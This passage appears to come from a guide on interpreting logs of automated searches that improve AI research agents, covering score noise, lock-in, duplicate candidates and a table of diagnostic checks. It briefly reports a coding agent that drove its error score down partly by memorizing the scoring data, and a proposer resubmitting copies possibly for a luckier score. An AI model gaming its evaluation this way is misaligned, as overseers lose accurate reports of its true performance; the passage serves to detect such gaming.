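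Many logs show only the best score so far, which can't fall even if the agent's true quality does. The scores of rejected candidates and fresh scores for the incumbent are more informative. Hu and Tang also scored every candidate on held-out questions in some searches. In those searches, the share of candidates that appeared to beat the incumbent fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20, while the share that did better on the held-out questions fell only from 50% to 16%. Lock-in could explain the difference, but most of the held-out gains in the later rounds were too small to distinguish from zero.

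Sometimes the scores can't separate the candidates. In the runs that *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) examined, almost every serious candidate scored within noise of the baseline. The researchers used a separate audit to find candidates that improved one part of the problem while damaging another.

When repeated searches produce different winners, the first thing to check is how much an unchanged agent's score varies between runs. Ye and colleagues ran a web agent three times on the same 180 tasks, and its best and worst runs differed by 4.4 points. The difference was 7.8 points when the agent had a memory that it rewrote as it worked. Repeated searches can also support opposite conclusions. Xu and colleagues trained a model with the same method and different random seeds, and the number of problems it lost for each one it gained ranged from 0.55, a net gain, to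 1.53, a net loss.

Unchanged resubmissions are easy to miss if nobody compares the code. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent whose proposer returned essentially its starting version in at least 10 of 104 runs. Luo and colleagues merge candidates whose code is identical apart from its built-in documentation, so that copies don't take up several places in the race.

Other suspicious scores have causes besides luck. One of the two coding agents in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) pushed its error score as low as it could, partly by memorizing the data used to score it. A limit on output length can instead make a good method look bad. In the audit by Xu and colleagues, such a limit cut off longer answers, which made the most effective training method look like the most destructive one. They found this by re-analysing records they already had.

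| Sign in the log | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A gain vanishes on re-scoring | The version won on a lucky batch | Run it and the starting agent on the same new tasks |
| The search accepts many small steps | It is accepting noise | Compare the latest version directly with the starting agent, and count how often the rule accepts unchanged copies |
| The score never falls | The log shows only the best stored score | Plot every candidate's score and re-score the incumbent |
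| An early jump, then only rejections | An inflated incumbent, or no good edits left | Re-score the incumbent, then a few rejected candidates |
| Repeated searches produce different winners | Noise is choosing, or several versions are equally good | Score all the winners on the same new tasks and compare their spread with the noise |
| The same version comes back as a new candidate | The proposer has run out of ideas or is trying for a luckier score | Compare the code without comments and pool all the scores |
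| All candidates score close to the starting agent | The edits are too small, or the batches are | Try larger edits on more tasks, or stop |
| The score is close to its limit | Memorized tasks or a flaw in the scoring | Test on unused tasks and read transcripts |
| Versions with longer outputs score badly | A length limit cuts them off | Count the episodes that reach the limit |
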